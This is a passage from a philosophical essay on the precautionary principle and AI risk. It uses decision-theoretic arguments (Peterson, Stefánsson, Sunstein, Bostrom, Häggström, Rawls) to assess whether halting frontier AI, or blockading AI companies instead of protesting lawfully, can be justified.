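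### A threshold for acceptable risk

A defender could give up PP(δ) and instead set a limit on the acceptable chance of catastrophe. If two acts risk equally bad catastrophes and only one exceeds the limit, the other is preferable. Stefánsson shows that this version is compatible with transitivity. But if people may still trade small risks for benefits on either side of the limit, it conflicts with sub-alternative dominance. Under that principle, if two plans divide into parts that do not affect one another, and each part of one plan is at least as good as the matching part of the other, the whole plan should be at least as good too.

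Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent, and a regulator is considering two AI systems with independent risks. Each would bring large benefits but raise the chance of catastrophe in its own part of the economy from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Each risk alone is below the threshold, so the regulator may judge each system worth approving. Together the systems carry a risk of about 1.2 per cent, compared with about 0.2 per cent if the regulator rejects both. The threshold rule therefore requires rejecting the pair, although approval was the better choice for each system considered separately.

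Stefánsson thinks this makes the rule impractical, because a regulator would have to consider together every product that anyone might ever propose. That may be too pessimistic, since the regulator could set a total limit and allot part of it to each system. It would have to reject some worthwhile systems because others had used up the limit, but a society worried about extinction might accept that.

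A defender can also reject even the weak form of Archimedes. Stefánsson finds it too implausible that no benefit could ever justify any added risk of catastrophe, and notes that most people support AI research despite its dangers because it promises benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better diagnoses. Protesters who want a halt are unlikely to accept that example. But they can reject this trade-off without rejecting all trade-offs, and few of them would give up all of modern medicine to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion.

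### Incomparable values and unknown probabilities

Boyer-Kassem left open the possibility that precaution works best where values are incomparable. Peterson had suggested extending the theorem with a rule that if two options are incomparable and a person may choose one, they may also choose the other. Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could complete the extension, because both the Archimedes and total order conditions would need rewriting.

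Stewart completes the argument without using Peterson's extra rule, which can fail. For example, one reasonable way of weighing values might rank unrestricted AI development first, regulation second and a moratorium last, while another reverses the order. Regulation and unrestricted development are then incomparable. But if people may choose only what comes first on some reasonable ranking, they may choose unrestricted development and not regulation.

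Stewart uses a choice function, C, instead of a ranking. It takes a set of options and returns the acceptable ones. Two options can both be acceptable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. Likelihoods may be incomparable too. Precaution requires that C({X, Y}) = {X} if Y is sufficiently more likely than X to end in catastrophe. The replacement for Archimedes requires only that there is at least one pair of acts for which Y still belongs to C({X, Y}). Both acts must have the same possible outcomes, of which exactly one is catastrophic and none is negligibly unlikely.

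The two conditions contradict each other, because precaution rules out Y in every such pair and the other condition allows it in one. Incomparability therefore can't be used to defend precaution. If nobody can compare the cures that AI might bring with the deaths it might cause, the natural conclusion is that both continuing and halting are permissible. Precaution forbids continuing, and that requires claiming that avoiding catastrophe matters more.

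Stewart's theorem is more general than Peterson's but easier for a defender of the principle to reject. It assumes that a sufficiently greater risk is acceptable in at least one case. A defender who takes "sufficiently greater" to mean too great for any benefit to justify will deny this. Stefánsson derives such a case from small trade-offs that are much harder to refuse.

Stewart also describes a way to combine trade-offs with precaution. Under deep uncertainty, a decision-maker can consider every probability that the evidence does not exclude. They keep only the acts that have the highest expected value under at least one of those probabilities, then choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest.

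Suppose a government's evidence puts the danger of AI between one in a million and 10 per cent. With the values in the four-state example, continued development is worth from about 99 to −99,910, and an enforced moratorium is worth 0. Both options pass the first stage, and the second stage selects the moratorium.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, and a chance of between one in ten million and one in ten thousand that it is dangerous and a blockade would stop it. The blockade's expected value is then between about 0.9 units lower and 99 units higher than that of lawful protest. Both acts pass the first stage again, but the second stage selects lawful protest because the blockade does worse at the pessimistic end of the range. If a protester could show that the chance that AI is dangerous and a blockade would stop it was at least one in 100,000, the second stage would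 select the blockade.

Stewart notes that Bartha and co-authors reverse the order, putting the avoidance of catastrophe before expected value. This order is closer to what most supporters of precaution want, but it gives up the trade-offs that Stewart's rule was meant to keep.

### Rules that the theorems do not reach

The theorems apply to rules that choose between acts by comparing how likely they are to end in catastrophe. Maximin is not affected because it ranks a 1 per cent and a 99 per cent chance of the same worst outcome as equally good. It therefore satisfies Archimedes trivially but violates PP(δ). This makes it consistent with Peterson's other conditions, but that consistency is little reason to favor it.

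Stefánsson's results also don't cover complete ignorance, where nobody can compare any likelihoods. A protester can't appeal to that exception, because the usual argument for a blockade is that it makes catastrophe less likely than a march would.

The theorems also do not apply to procedural constraints such as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. A government can follow that principle and still choose by expected value.

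Peterson himself defends precaution as a rule of evidence. He discusses a 2006 drug trial in London in which six healthy volunteers received a new antibody at almost the same time and became critically ill. Researchers who had assumed that the drug was dangerous until they had good evidence that it was safe would probably have waited to see how one volunteer reacted before treating the next. That assumption would have made them more careful without a new decision rule. Peterson's version also requires assessors to consider all expert views, according to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*.

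However, Peterson rejects a general reversal of the burden of proof. He argues that people who already believe genetically modified food is safe should not have to change their minds without being given a reason. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use his version to support a ban on AI until developers prove it safe. In *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, Juzaszek (2025) notes another tension, between the precautionary principle and the principle that legal rules should rest only on current scientific knowledge.

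A rule of evidence can lead a protester to use a higher estimate of the danger from AI, but the protester still needs a decision rule to choose between the march and the blockade.

### No limit on disruption

Suppose the protester accepts the rule that always minimises the chance of catastrophe and considers other harms only to break ties. If there is any chance that AI is dangerous and the blockade would stop it, and no chance that the blockade would backfire, the rule requires the blockade. It does so even at a chance of one in a billion, when the expected benefit is a thousandth of a unit and the disruption does a whole unit of harm.

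The rule would give the same answer if the blockade cost a million units or cut off a hospital. It would require the protester to return every day as long as each visit reduced the risk slightly, and to choose a more disruptive tactic whenever that reduced the risk slightly more. It does not exclude violence. If the blockade were slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one, the rule would forbid it just as absolutely.

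PP(δ) is less extreme about a single blockade, because such a small reduction in risk would not count as sufficient. But suppose each blockade reduces the chance of catastrophe by one in ten million, and a reduction of one in ten thousand is sufficient. PP(δ) then favors a campaign of a thousand blockades over none, whatever the campaign's downsides, but it gives no reason to carry out any particular blockade. The threshold version gives no guidance if the risk is well above the threshold with or without the blockade.

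Most protesters accept limits. Someone might block an office door but let an ambulance through, even if stopping it would bring slightly more publicity. That person is either weighing a small change in catastrophic risk against an ordinary harm, which is the kind of trade-off described in the Archimedes condition, or following a separate moral rule against endangering bystanders. The rule avoids the trade-off, but it has to come from outside the precautionary principle.

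## Does precaution defeat itself?

Peterson's theorems apply to exact rules for comparing risks, but a simpler objection applies to the strong precautionary principle as most people would read it. Sunstein (2002) argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that regulating an activity and leaving it alone both carry risks, so the principle, taken literally, forbids every option and can't lead to any policy.

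As Sunstein states it, the principle requires regulation of any possible harm to health, safety or the environment, however costly that regulation is. He includes a plausibility threshold, since nobody thinks one person's alarm is enough to require regulation, but he sets it very low.

Regulation itself can easily cross such a low threshold. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients may die while waiting for a drug that works. Supporters of genetically modified food make a similar complaint about restrictions on it, as with Golden Rice, which is modified to supply vitamin A. Regulation can also replace one danger with another. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and people who can't afford tap water with the arsenic removed may turn to private wells that contain more of it.

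Regulation may cause deaths just by costing money, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. The estimates Sunstein cites range from one death for every $7 million of regulatory costs to one for every $50 million, though he notes that researchers dispute the effect. A proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year, which might have caused as many as 30 deaths a year. The limit might have saved over 100 lives a year, or as few as six. A regulator who had to avoid every possible risk could neither adopt the limit nor reject it.

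### Why people see only one side

Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. One reason is loss aversion. People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so the harm a new technology might do seems worse than missing out on its benefits. People also tend to assume that nature is benign, and to worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes. Once they picture a terrible outcome, they may stop asking how likely it is. Sunstein says that during the October 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, people took precautions out of proportion to the danger, and that some precautions, such as extra driving, probably increased their risk.

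These tendencies could explain some of the support for halting AI, but others work in the opposite direction. Ethics Unwrapped notes that people often give more weight to what they can observe now, such as profits from an AI product, than to an abstract future danger. Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, so the danger may also come to mind less easily than a plane crash does. And explaining why people fear something doesn't show that they fear it too much.

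### Manson's many gods

Manson raised a similar objection to what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires a remedy for any possible catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell compare his objection to a familiar one against Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. But there might also be a god who punishes people for believing merely to be safe. If a bare possibility is enough to justify a choice, the same reasoning supports both belief and unbelief.

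Any precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe in the long run. For example, halting AI might leave humanity defenceless against a plague that AI would have stopped. Someone who must prevent every possible catastrophe would then have to both halt AI and not halt it.

Zhao's *Final paper for PHIL321* quotes Manson's conclusion that a possible catastrophe can't rationally compel a remedy unless people know that the remedy won't itself be catastrophic. This condition is too demanding, because nobody could know that about a worldwide policy. Taken strictly, it would rule out almost every large precaution.

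### Can anyone repair the principle?

A plausibility threshold rules out the vengeful god and most other invented catastrophes. However, Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the harm from a precaution also passes the threshold. The possibility that a halt to AI would push development towards less careful developers might well pass it.

Other defenders reply that Sunstein attacks a principle hardly anyone holds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that in historical cases the dangers of regulating and not regulating were usually unequal. LSE's *Risky Business* gives the example of crossing a road, which precaution doesn't forbid because even the worst outcome would be local. These replies answer the arsenic example well but are less useful for AI, because people on both sides say the other side's policy could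 end in disaster for everyone.

Steel rejects two further replies. Per Sandin suggested applying the principle only to the danger at issue in a given context. On this view, a doctor who gives a patient antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection, and the growth of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel answers that nothing justifies ignoring a serious and plausible harm. The second reply is that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to do good, so a government should worry less about benefits it prevents. Steel objects that regulating is also an action, so a patient denied a cure by a ban could reasonably say that the government had harmed them.

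Steel's solution is his consistency rule, under which a version of the principle can't justify a remedy that it also forbids. He thinks climate change could be catastrophic because many millions of people might suffer severely. An effective carbon tax might cost between 1 and 3.5 per cent of the world's output by 2050, which he doesn't consider a catastrophe. A version of the principle that applies only to catastrophes can therefore support the tax without forbidding it.

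A halt to AI is a harder case. Manson, reviewing Steel's book, complained that Steel never makes clear what counts as a catastrophe or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. If severe suffering for many millions of people counts, a halt that delayed cures for common diseases might be catastrophic too, and Steel's rule would prevent this version of the principle from justifying the halt. Supporters of a halt could avoid this by restricting the principle to human extinction, but they could then no longer use it against smaller harms, such as job losses. They would also still have to consider whether a halt could itself make extinction more likely.

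Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can repair the precautionary principle, because each attempt to make it more precise exposes it to new objections. If it requires a lot of evidence, it no longer applies when the science is uncertain, which is when people wanted to use it. If it sets no limit on precautions, there is nearly always another one to take. If it requires only cost-effective precautions, someone has to do the cost-benefit analysis it was supposed to replace. They suspect the principle is plausible only because it is vague, though they accept that a vague principle may still be useful for uniting people with shared concerns.

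The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that precaution is a principle rather than a rule, and that people can make it precise for each situation. This reasonable answer saves precaution from the charge that every version defeats itself. But people who want to halt AI and people who don't will make the principle precise in different ways, and they can't use it to settle which is right.

### What a halt to AI could cost

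Nick Bostrom's earlier work introduced many people to the dangers of superintelligence, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) emphasizes the harm of going without it. He notes that 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette.

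In his simplest model, Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means when x is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

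In practice developers could wait while researchers made the technology safer. If the initial risk is p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, Bostrom calculates the best delay as

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. With an initial risk of 10 per cent that halves every year, the best delay is about 1.6 years. If the risk falls by only a tenth each year, the best delay is zero.

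This last result depends on an unrealistic death rate. Launching at once would give people a 90 per cent chance of surviving the launch. Waiting a year would raise that chance to 91 per cent, but in the model 2.5 per cent of people would die during the wait, so only 88.7 per cent would survive both the wait and the launch. However, 170,000 deaths a day amounts to less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. At that rate, about 90.3 per cent would survive both, and waiting would be better. Bostrom's model spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today are far from death, so it exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

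In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, because safety researchers learn most when they can study the actual system. He therefore argues more against an immediate or permanent halt than against a pause at that later stage.

A halt could also do economic damage. If it cost $100 billion a year, it might lead to between 2,000 and about 14,000 deaths a year by the estimates Sunstein cites, though these are old and disputed. Bostrom adds that a recession could make people see the world as a fight over limited resources, leading to more conflict.

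AI might also reduce other dangers, for instance by helping to counter new bioweapons or avoid wars, and a pause would leave people without that help for longer. But Bostrom also warns that systems just short of superintelligence could make bioweapons easier to produce and wars more likely. A pause might avoid that danger if it began before developers built such systems, but could prolong it if it began soon afterwards.

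Development might also continue during a halt, in secret or in less cooperative countries. If governments exempted national security, development could move into military programmes with less public oversight. A worldwide ban with inspections would make this harder, but Bostrom fears such a ban could become permanent or its enforcers could become oppressive. Computer hardware might also improve during a ban, so lifting the ban could cause a sudden and dangerous jump in capability.

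Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely most of these problems are. Under a version of the principle with a very low threshold, listing them may be enough to forbid a halt, but a higher threshold requires evidence about each of them.

### Replies to Bostrom

Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and many people care about that. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. That is still a large risk, but far below 97 per cent.

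Haggstrom also thinks that hardly anyone would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his guess seems at least as plausible as the assumption that people simply want to maximize their expected years of life. He adds that Bostrom never discusses consent. Haggstrom argues that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

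A critic online pointed out that in Bostrom's simplest model, killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Most people would find this monstrous. Bostrom has told critics of the paper that he doesn't consider its perspective the whole truth about ethics, only one that may belong in a more complex view.

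These replies weaken the case for accepting a very high risk from AI. But a halt could still cause serious losses, and Sunstein's argument requires only that possibility.

### When the protest is the danger

The same argument applies to a blockade. Protesters would have to consider several of the ways Bostrom says campaigning for a pause could go wrong. AI companies might unite to play down the danger and push safety researchers aside. If people ignored the warnings and no catastrophe followed, they might stop listening to anyone who warned about AI, including people who had never joined a blockade. Some campaigners might turn to extremism or violence, and opinions about AI could become so polarized that governments couldn't pass careful laws.

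Lawful campaigns carry some of these risks too, so only the risk that disruption adds counts against a blockade. Campaigns may also have benefits, and Bostrom accepts that even a failed campaign for a pause might lead to more funding for AI safety.

Suppose a protester follows a principle that forbids any act that might contribute to a catastrophe. A blockade might provoke a backlash that defeats a safety law, so the principle forbids it. But a lawful march might fail where a blockade would have succeeded, so the principle seems to forbid the march too. A blockade could also encourage someone to try something more violent, but so could years of ignored marches.

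The case for the blockade usually depends on a series of events in which publicity changes opinion, opinion produces a law, and the law prevents a catastrophe. The danger of backlash depends on a similar series, in which the blockade angers people and their anger defeats a law that would have prevented a catastrophe. The protester might dismiss this danger as too speculative, but a threshold that excludes it will probably exclude the case for the blockade as well.

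### Two changes to the table

Minimax regret and leximin don't lead to this kind of paralysis, because they compare the options instead of forbidding any act with a serious risk. They favored the blockade in some versions of the four-state example, but small changes to the example reverse those results.

Suppose first that safe AI is worth 1,000,000 instead of 100, so that its benefits are as large as the harm of a catastrophe. That value is still modest by Bostrom's standards. In his simplest model, success adds 1,360 years of life and catastrophe takes away 40, so the gain is 34 times the loss.

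| State of the world | Value of lawful protest | Value of blockade | Regret of lawful protest | Regret of blockade |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous and decisive | −1,000,000 | −1 | 999,999 | 0 |
| Dangerous, not decisive | −1,000,000 | −1,000,001 | 0 | 1 |
| Safe and decisive | 1,000,000 | −1 | 0 | 1,000,001 |
| Safe, not decisive | 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest regret | | | 999,999 | 1,000,001 |

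Minimax regret now selects lawful protest, because the worst mistake is to stop a safe and hugely beneficial technology. Maximin and leximin give the larger benefits no weight here, so maximin still selects lawful protest by one unit, and leximin still selects the blockade if the worst cases are tied.

The comparison of expected values changes too. If the danger of AI is independent of whether the blockade would be decisive, the blockade can now have the higher expected value only if AI is more likely to be dangerous than safe. With the original figures, a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous could be enough.

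We can now restore the original value of 100 and add a state in which lawful protest would win a regulation that stops a dangerous technology, but a blockade would provoke a backlash that defeats the regulation. In this state, lawful protest is worth 0 and the blockade is worth −1,000,001.

| State of the world | Value of lawful protest | Value of blockade | Regret of lawful protest | Regret of blockade |
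|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous and decisive | −1,000,000 | −1 | 999,999 | 0 |
| Dangerous, not decisive | −1,000,000 | −1,000,001 | 0 | 1 |
| Safe and decisive | 100 | −1 | 0 | 101 |
| Safe, not decisive | 100 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Dangerous, with backlash | 0 | −1,000,001 | 0 | 1,000,001 |
| Largest regret | | | 999,999 | 1,000,001 |

Minimax regret again selects lawful protest by two units. If every catastrophe is worth exactly −1,000,000, the worst cases are tied and leximin also switches to lawful protest. Each option now ends in catastrophe in two states, and the third-worst outcome is 0 for lawful protest and −1 for the blockade.

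A supporter of the blockade could reverse these results by adding more possibilities. Suppose that in one additional state, only a blockade would win a law that made AI safe without stopping it. Lawful protest is worth −1,000,000 in that state and the blockade is worth 99, so the largest regret of lawful protest rises to 1,000,099. Minimax regret then selects the blockade again.

The option leximin selects can change even if nobody adds a new possibility. Someone could split the state in which a blockade stops a dangerous technology into two, depending on whether legislators or engineers halt it. Lawful protest would then end in catastrophe in three states and the blockade in two, so leximin would select the blockade. It seems absurd that the choice between lawful protest and a blockade should depend on this split.

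Weighting the states by degrees of membership, as Dominitz and Manski propose, would make the choice less arbitrary. In the table with the backlash, weighted minimax regret selects the blockade roughly when the state in which it stops a dangerous technology has a higher degree of membership than the state in which it defeats a regulation, provided neither degree is tiny. But the protester then has to judge whether a blockade is more likely to help or to backfire, which is much the same judgement that expected value requires. Without weights, the choice depends on which possibilities the protester includes in the table, and these cautious rules provide no way to decide which ones to include.

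## From a rule for governments to a permission for protesters

A common defence of disruptive protest doesn't apply a decision rule to the protester's own options at all. It holds that society ought to halt frontier AI as a precaution, that the government has not done so, and that protesters may therefore step in. The precautionary principle alone does not get them that far, because it places duties on governments and developers without appointing anyone to enforce those duties. Written out in full, the argument needs at least these steps:

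1. The precautionary principle requires a moratorium on frontier AI.
2. The government has failed to impose one.
3. Lawful protest is inadequate to change this.
4. A blockade would help to bring a moratorium about.
5. If a government fails to take a precaution that it owes people, and lawful protest is inadequate, citizens may break the law when doing so would help.
6. A blockade of a frontier AI company is therefore permissible.

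The fifth premise is easy to leave out, but without it the conclusion doesn't follow.

Only a strong version of the principle supports the first premise, and only if a moratorium is a proportionate remedy. Protesters might prefer to claim less. In *Can Climate Civil Disobedience be Justified?*, Bamford (2023) notes that climate protesters rarely demand one exact set of policies and mostly want a response that matches the urgency of the problem. AI protesters could likewise say that precaution requires much stricter measures than those in force. But a government that had passed some safety laws could then deny that it had failed, and the protesters would have to show that its laws were too weak.

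### Has the government failed?

No government has imposed a moratorium on frontier AI, but that is a failure only if some government had a duty to impose one. The Freedom Riders, who challenged segregation on buses in the American South in 1961, could point to a duty their government had. Delmas (2018), in *A Duty to Resist*, describes how they showed, by breaking local law, that federal law needed to be enforced. AI protesters can't point to a government duty that definite. The closest they have is the human rights argument of Druzin and colleagues, which is open to challenge and leaves states free to choose how to meet the duty.

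How much one government could achieve also matters. García Gibson (2022), in *Cambio climático y desobediencia coercitiva* (climate change and coercive disobedience), argues that a large emitter such as the United States could limit or at least postpone warming by acting alone. A national halt to AI might achieve less if developers elsewhere carried on. Bamford considers a similar worry about climate policy, that other countries will emit more, and compares the situation to a firing squad. Someone who refuses to shoot an innocent person has not killed them, even if the others still fire. This is a good reason not to take part in a wrong, but not a precautionary one, because refusing does not prevent the death.

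### Is lawful protest inadequate, and would a blockade help?

In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says protesters need not exhaust every lawful means, as long as past appeals have shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic". In extreme cases, such as a legislature banning the religion of a weak minority, he would not require them to try lawful means first.

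A protester who expects a catastrophe within a few years has little time to find out whether the majority is immovable. But protesters can't use precaution to set the deadline. If they assume the earliest possible date, they will always find lawful protest too slow, since the catastrophe might arrive next week. The third premise would then hold for any catastrophe as soon as someone feared it, and the requirement of last resort would not rule out any disruptive protest.

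The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed, as the studies of climate protests showed. García Gibson adds that protest is less likely than lobbying and party work to decide policy, although it may help a sympathetic party pass its proposals. Bamford says that disobedience is justified only if we expect it to work, and leaves open whether climate disobedience will work.

Rawls first asks whether people have a right to disobey the law and then, as a separate question, whether it would be wise to use that right. A protester who relies on precaution can't separate the two so neatly, because the argument's only reason for breaking the law is that doing so would help prevent a catastrophe. Calling a blockade a protective measure, and saying that uncertainty about its effects is no reason to postpone it, doesn't solve this problem. That uncertainty includes the chance of a backlash, and it doesn't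 justify going ahead either.

### Rawls on clear injustice

Rawls would probably have rejected the fifth premise. He thought civil disobedience should normally be limited to "substantial and clear injustice", by which he meant serious violations of equal liberty and blatant denials of equal opportunity. If a state denies a minority the vote, people can see the wrong in the institution itself without studying its effects.

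Rawls treated the difference principle, his rule that economic inequalities should benefit the worst-off, differently. Whether a policy violates it depends on "theoretical and speculative beliefs", statistics and hunches, so reasonable people disagree and protesters find it hard to convince others of their good faith. He therefore thought people should not normally use civil disobedience against tax laws and should leave such disputes to ordinary politics.

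The difference principle is the part of Rawls's theory most closely related to maximin. If Rawls would not let people break the law to enforce it, he would hardly let them do so to enforce maximin against a technology whose effects are harder to predict than those of a tax. *A Tolerated Margin of Mess?*, an essay on disobedience in democracies, similarly concludes that a government's decision to invest in nuclear power would not warrant civil disobedience on Rawls's test.

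Rawls also distinguished civil disobedience from obstruction. He saw civil disobedience as a way of addressing the majority, which may warn them but "is not itself a threat". A blockade that delayed an AI company's staff for a morning to make a public point might count as civil disobedience, but one meant to keep the company shut until it met the protesters' demands would not.

Many philosophers now accept wider limits than these. The same essay reports an objection from Peter Singer, who noticed that Rawls thought cruelty to animals wrong but not unjust, so his theory could not license disobedience against it. Someone protesting against AI development could similarly argue that recklessly endangering everyone is a grave wrong whether or not it counts as an injustice. This is persuasive about how serious the wrong would be, but it doesn't remove Rawls's other concern, that the majority must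 be able to recognise the wrong.

Bertram (2018) points out in *A superb new book on the duty of resistance*, a review of Delmas, that Rawls wrote only about a nearly just society. Delmas argues that outside such a society the usual reasons for obeying the law can also require people to resist injustice. These reasons include fairness and the Samaritan duty to help people in peril (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). She thinks the resistance may even be uncivil, meaning covert, evasive, violent or offensive.

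The Samaritan duty seems to fit the AI case, since the protesters believe that billions of people are in peril. But people ordinarily have this duty when they can see the peril, as when someone is drowning, and the peril from AI is disputed. Delmas's theory widens what people may do about an injustice, but a protester who uses it must still show that there is one. Alan Carter's *In Defence of Radical Disobedience* relies on our duties to prevent harm to future generations, which again raises the question of how likely the harm is.

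### Risk imposed without consent

A protester can answer Rawls by saying that the injustice is already happening. On this view, AI companies wrong people by exposing them to a grave danger without asking them, even if no catastrophe follows. The protester doesn't have to prove that AI will kill people, just as a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a drunk driver would have hit someone.

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) begins with residents of Chandler, Arizona, who objected when Google tested self-driving cars on their streets. One car had nearly hit a couple's ten-year-old son, and his mother complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be part of a "beta test". The cars never injured this family, but Maheshwari and Nyholm think the company still wronged them.

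Philosophers explain such wrongs in several ways. Aaron James appeals to people's interest in controlling the dangers they face, while Rahul Kumar appeals to the standards of safety people may legitimately expect from others. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk on someone to laying traps in their path, because both leave the person with fewer safe options. Maheshwari and Nyholm describe the wrong as domination, in which one party has unchecked power to endanger another who often cannot avoid, resist or contest it.

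Frontier AI fits this last description well. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström thinks a new model might endanger. This complaint also fits Rawls's theory better than a forecast does, because unchecked power over other people's lives seems to deny their equal standing.

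The complaint still depends on some evidence of danger. Häggström observes that even crossing a street carries a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. Yet nobody needs the world's consent to cross a street. People also disagree about whether frontier AI is dangerous, while everyone agrees that drunk driving is.

A closer comparison might be pointing a found gun at a stranger without checking whether it is loaded. This is wrong even if the gun turns out to be empty, and even if nobody could have estimated the odds. But it is wrong because guns are often loaded, and pointing a harmless object at the stranger would not be wrong for that reason. The argument from consent does not require a protester to prove the outcome, but the outcome must still meet a threshold of plausibility.

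Häggström accepts that requiring each person's consent would prohibit nearly every large project, and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. If the wrong is that nobody asked the public, a fair vote would correct it, even if voters chose to continue and the chance of catastrophe stayed the same. If the wrong is instead domination, effective public control over developers might be enough. The argument therefore supports a blockade demanding a public decision better than one demanding a moratorium, though protesters could reasonably ask for a halt until the public had decided.

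### Enforcing a minority's estimate

Protesters who complain that nobody consented to the companies' gamble are open to a similar complaint, since nobody chose them to decide how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept to continue AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2 per cent. Suppose he and a protester agree that the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, but the protester's limit is 0.1 per cent. Aaronson would continue and the protester would stop. A blockade that forced a halt would impose the protester's limit on Aaronson and everyone else.

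According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of civil disobedience have called it political "blackmail". In *Fight for your (climate) rights!*, Tretter and Centeno (2025) describe a similar charge from critics of the climate group Last Generation, who say its protests undermine democratic processes.

García Gibson's more exact version of the objection is that people have a duty not to influence a democratic process unlawfully, because those who do so have more influence than those who obey the law. He thinks persuasive disobedience is almost always acceptable, but coercive disobedience breaches this duty. He doubts that campaigners can keep claiming only to inform the public. Extinction Rebellion had carried out at least ten disruptive actions in London alone, and by then people knew its views.

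This duty protects only democratic processes that make enforceable rules, and a company's decision to train a new model is not one of them. The objection therefore would not apply to a blockade that put pressure only on the company, although the blockade would still interfere with people's lawful work. It also would not apply to a blockade that led voters to change their minds. It applies when protesters try to cause so much disruption that a government gives in without being persuaded.

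Protesters can reply that the democratic process leaves out many of the people at risk. Bamford says that climate campaigners see themselves as representing the future victims of climate change, some of whom are too young to vote, not yet born or citizens of other countries. AI protesters could say the same. Foreigners are the clearest case, because most of the people an American company might endanger have no vote in the United States. The argument is harder to make for future generations than it is with climate change. People born into a hotter world will suffer from it, but if AI kills everyone, later generations will never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong people who never exist.

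People without a vote could also benefit from AI. A child with an incurable disease might prefer to take the risk, and so might many people in poor countries. The protesters have not asked them either. This reply therefore supports giving unrepresented people a say, rather than assuming that they want a halt. In 2019 Extinction Rebellion demanded a citizens' assembly to decide on climate policy. García Gibson considers this demand less invasive than forcing a particular policy on a government.

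García Gibson answers the democratic objection by arguing that some coercive climate protests are undemocratic but still permissible. He thinks democratic decisions lose their protection when they violate basic rights, and he starts from an estimate that unchecked warming would cause 1.5 million deaths a year. He also argues that we defer to majorities partly because they can correct their mistakes later, but they could not bring back the dead or restore a stable climate once it was lost. An AI catastrophe would be at least as irreversible as these losses.

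But his argument works only if the threat is well established, since otherwise anyone could set democracy aside by describing something terrible. His *Undemocratic Climate Protests* (2021) also requires that infringing democratic rights be necessary to limit climate change. By that standard, the fourth premise would have to be that a moratorium could not come about without the blockade, which is much harder to defend than the claim that the blockade would help.

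### The same premises in other hands

Rawls held that if one minority is justified in civil disobedience, so is any other minority in relevantly similar circumstances. This principle provides a test of the bridging argument, because other groups can apply the same premises to their own fears.

An opponent of vaccines might fear that a new vaccine, given to billions of people, will have a terrible side effect that appears only after twenty years. Nobody can rule this out until then. The government has not halted vaccination, petitions have failed, and a blockade of a vaccination centre would attract attention. Someone who fears a reactor accident could make the same argument for blocking the site of a nuclear power station. An opponent of AI regulation who believes that a moratorium would leave humanity defenceless against a plague could also use it to justify blocking the entrance of the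 regulator's office. If the government compels people to accept the risk in any of these cases, the argument from consent applies as well.

AI protesters can't simply answer that their fears are true and other groups' are false, because every group would say the same. Ronald Dworkin wanted a theory that could judge disobedience by the kind of conviction behind it, without first settling who was right. *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, a reply to his paper of the same title, welcomes that aim but rejects his conclusion about nuclear missiles. Rawls also suggested that it is often wise to presume that injured groups' claims are equal, because each group is tempted to think its own claims as strong as anyone's.

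Rawls hoped that groups with equally good claims would form an alliance to limit the total amount of disobedience. Supporters and opponents of a moratorium could hardly do that. They would blockade each other, and the side with more people willing to face arrest would have an advantage unrelated to the evidence.

A threshold of expert support seems the obvious way to tell these cases apart. García Gibson relies on one when he answers the argument that fallible people should defer to a vote. Scientists agree almost unanimously that human activity is changing the climate and that continued emissions will probably kill or displace millions of people. Bamford similarly thinks it is now up to sceptics to publish better climate models.

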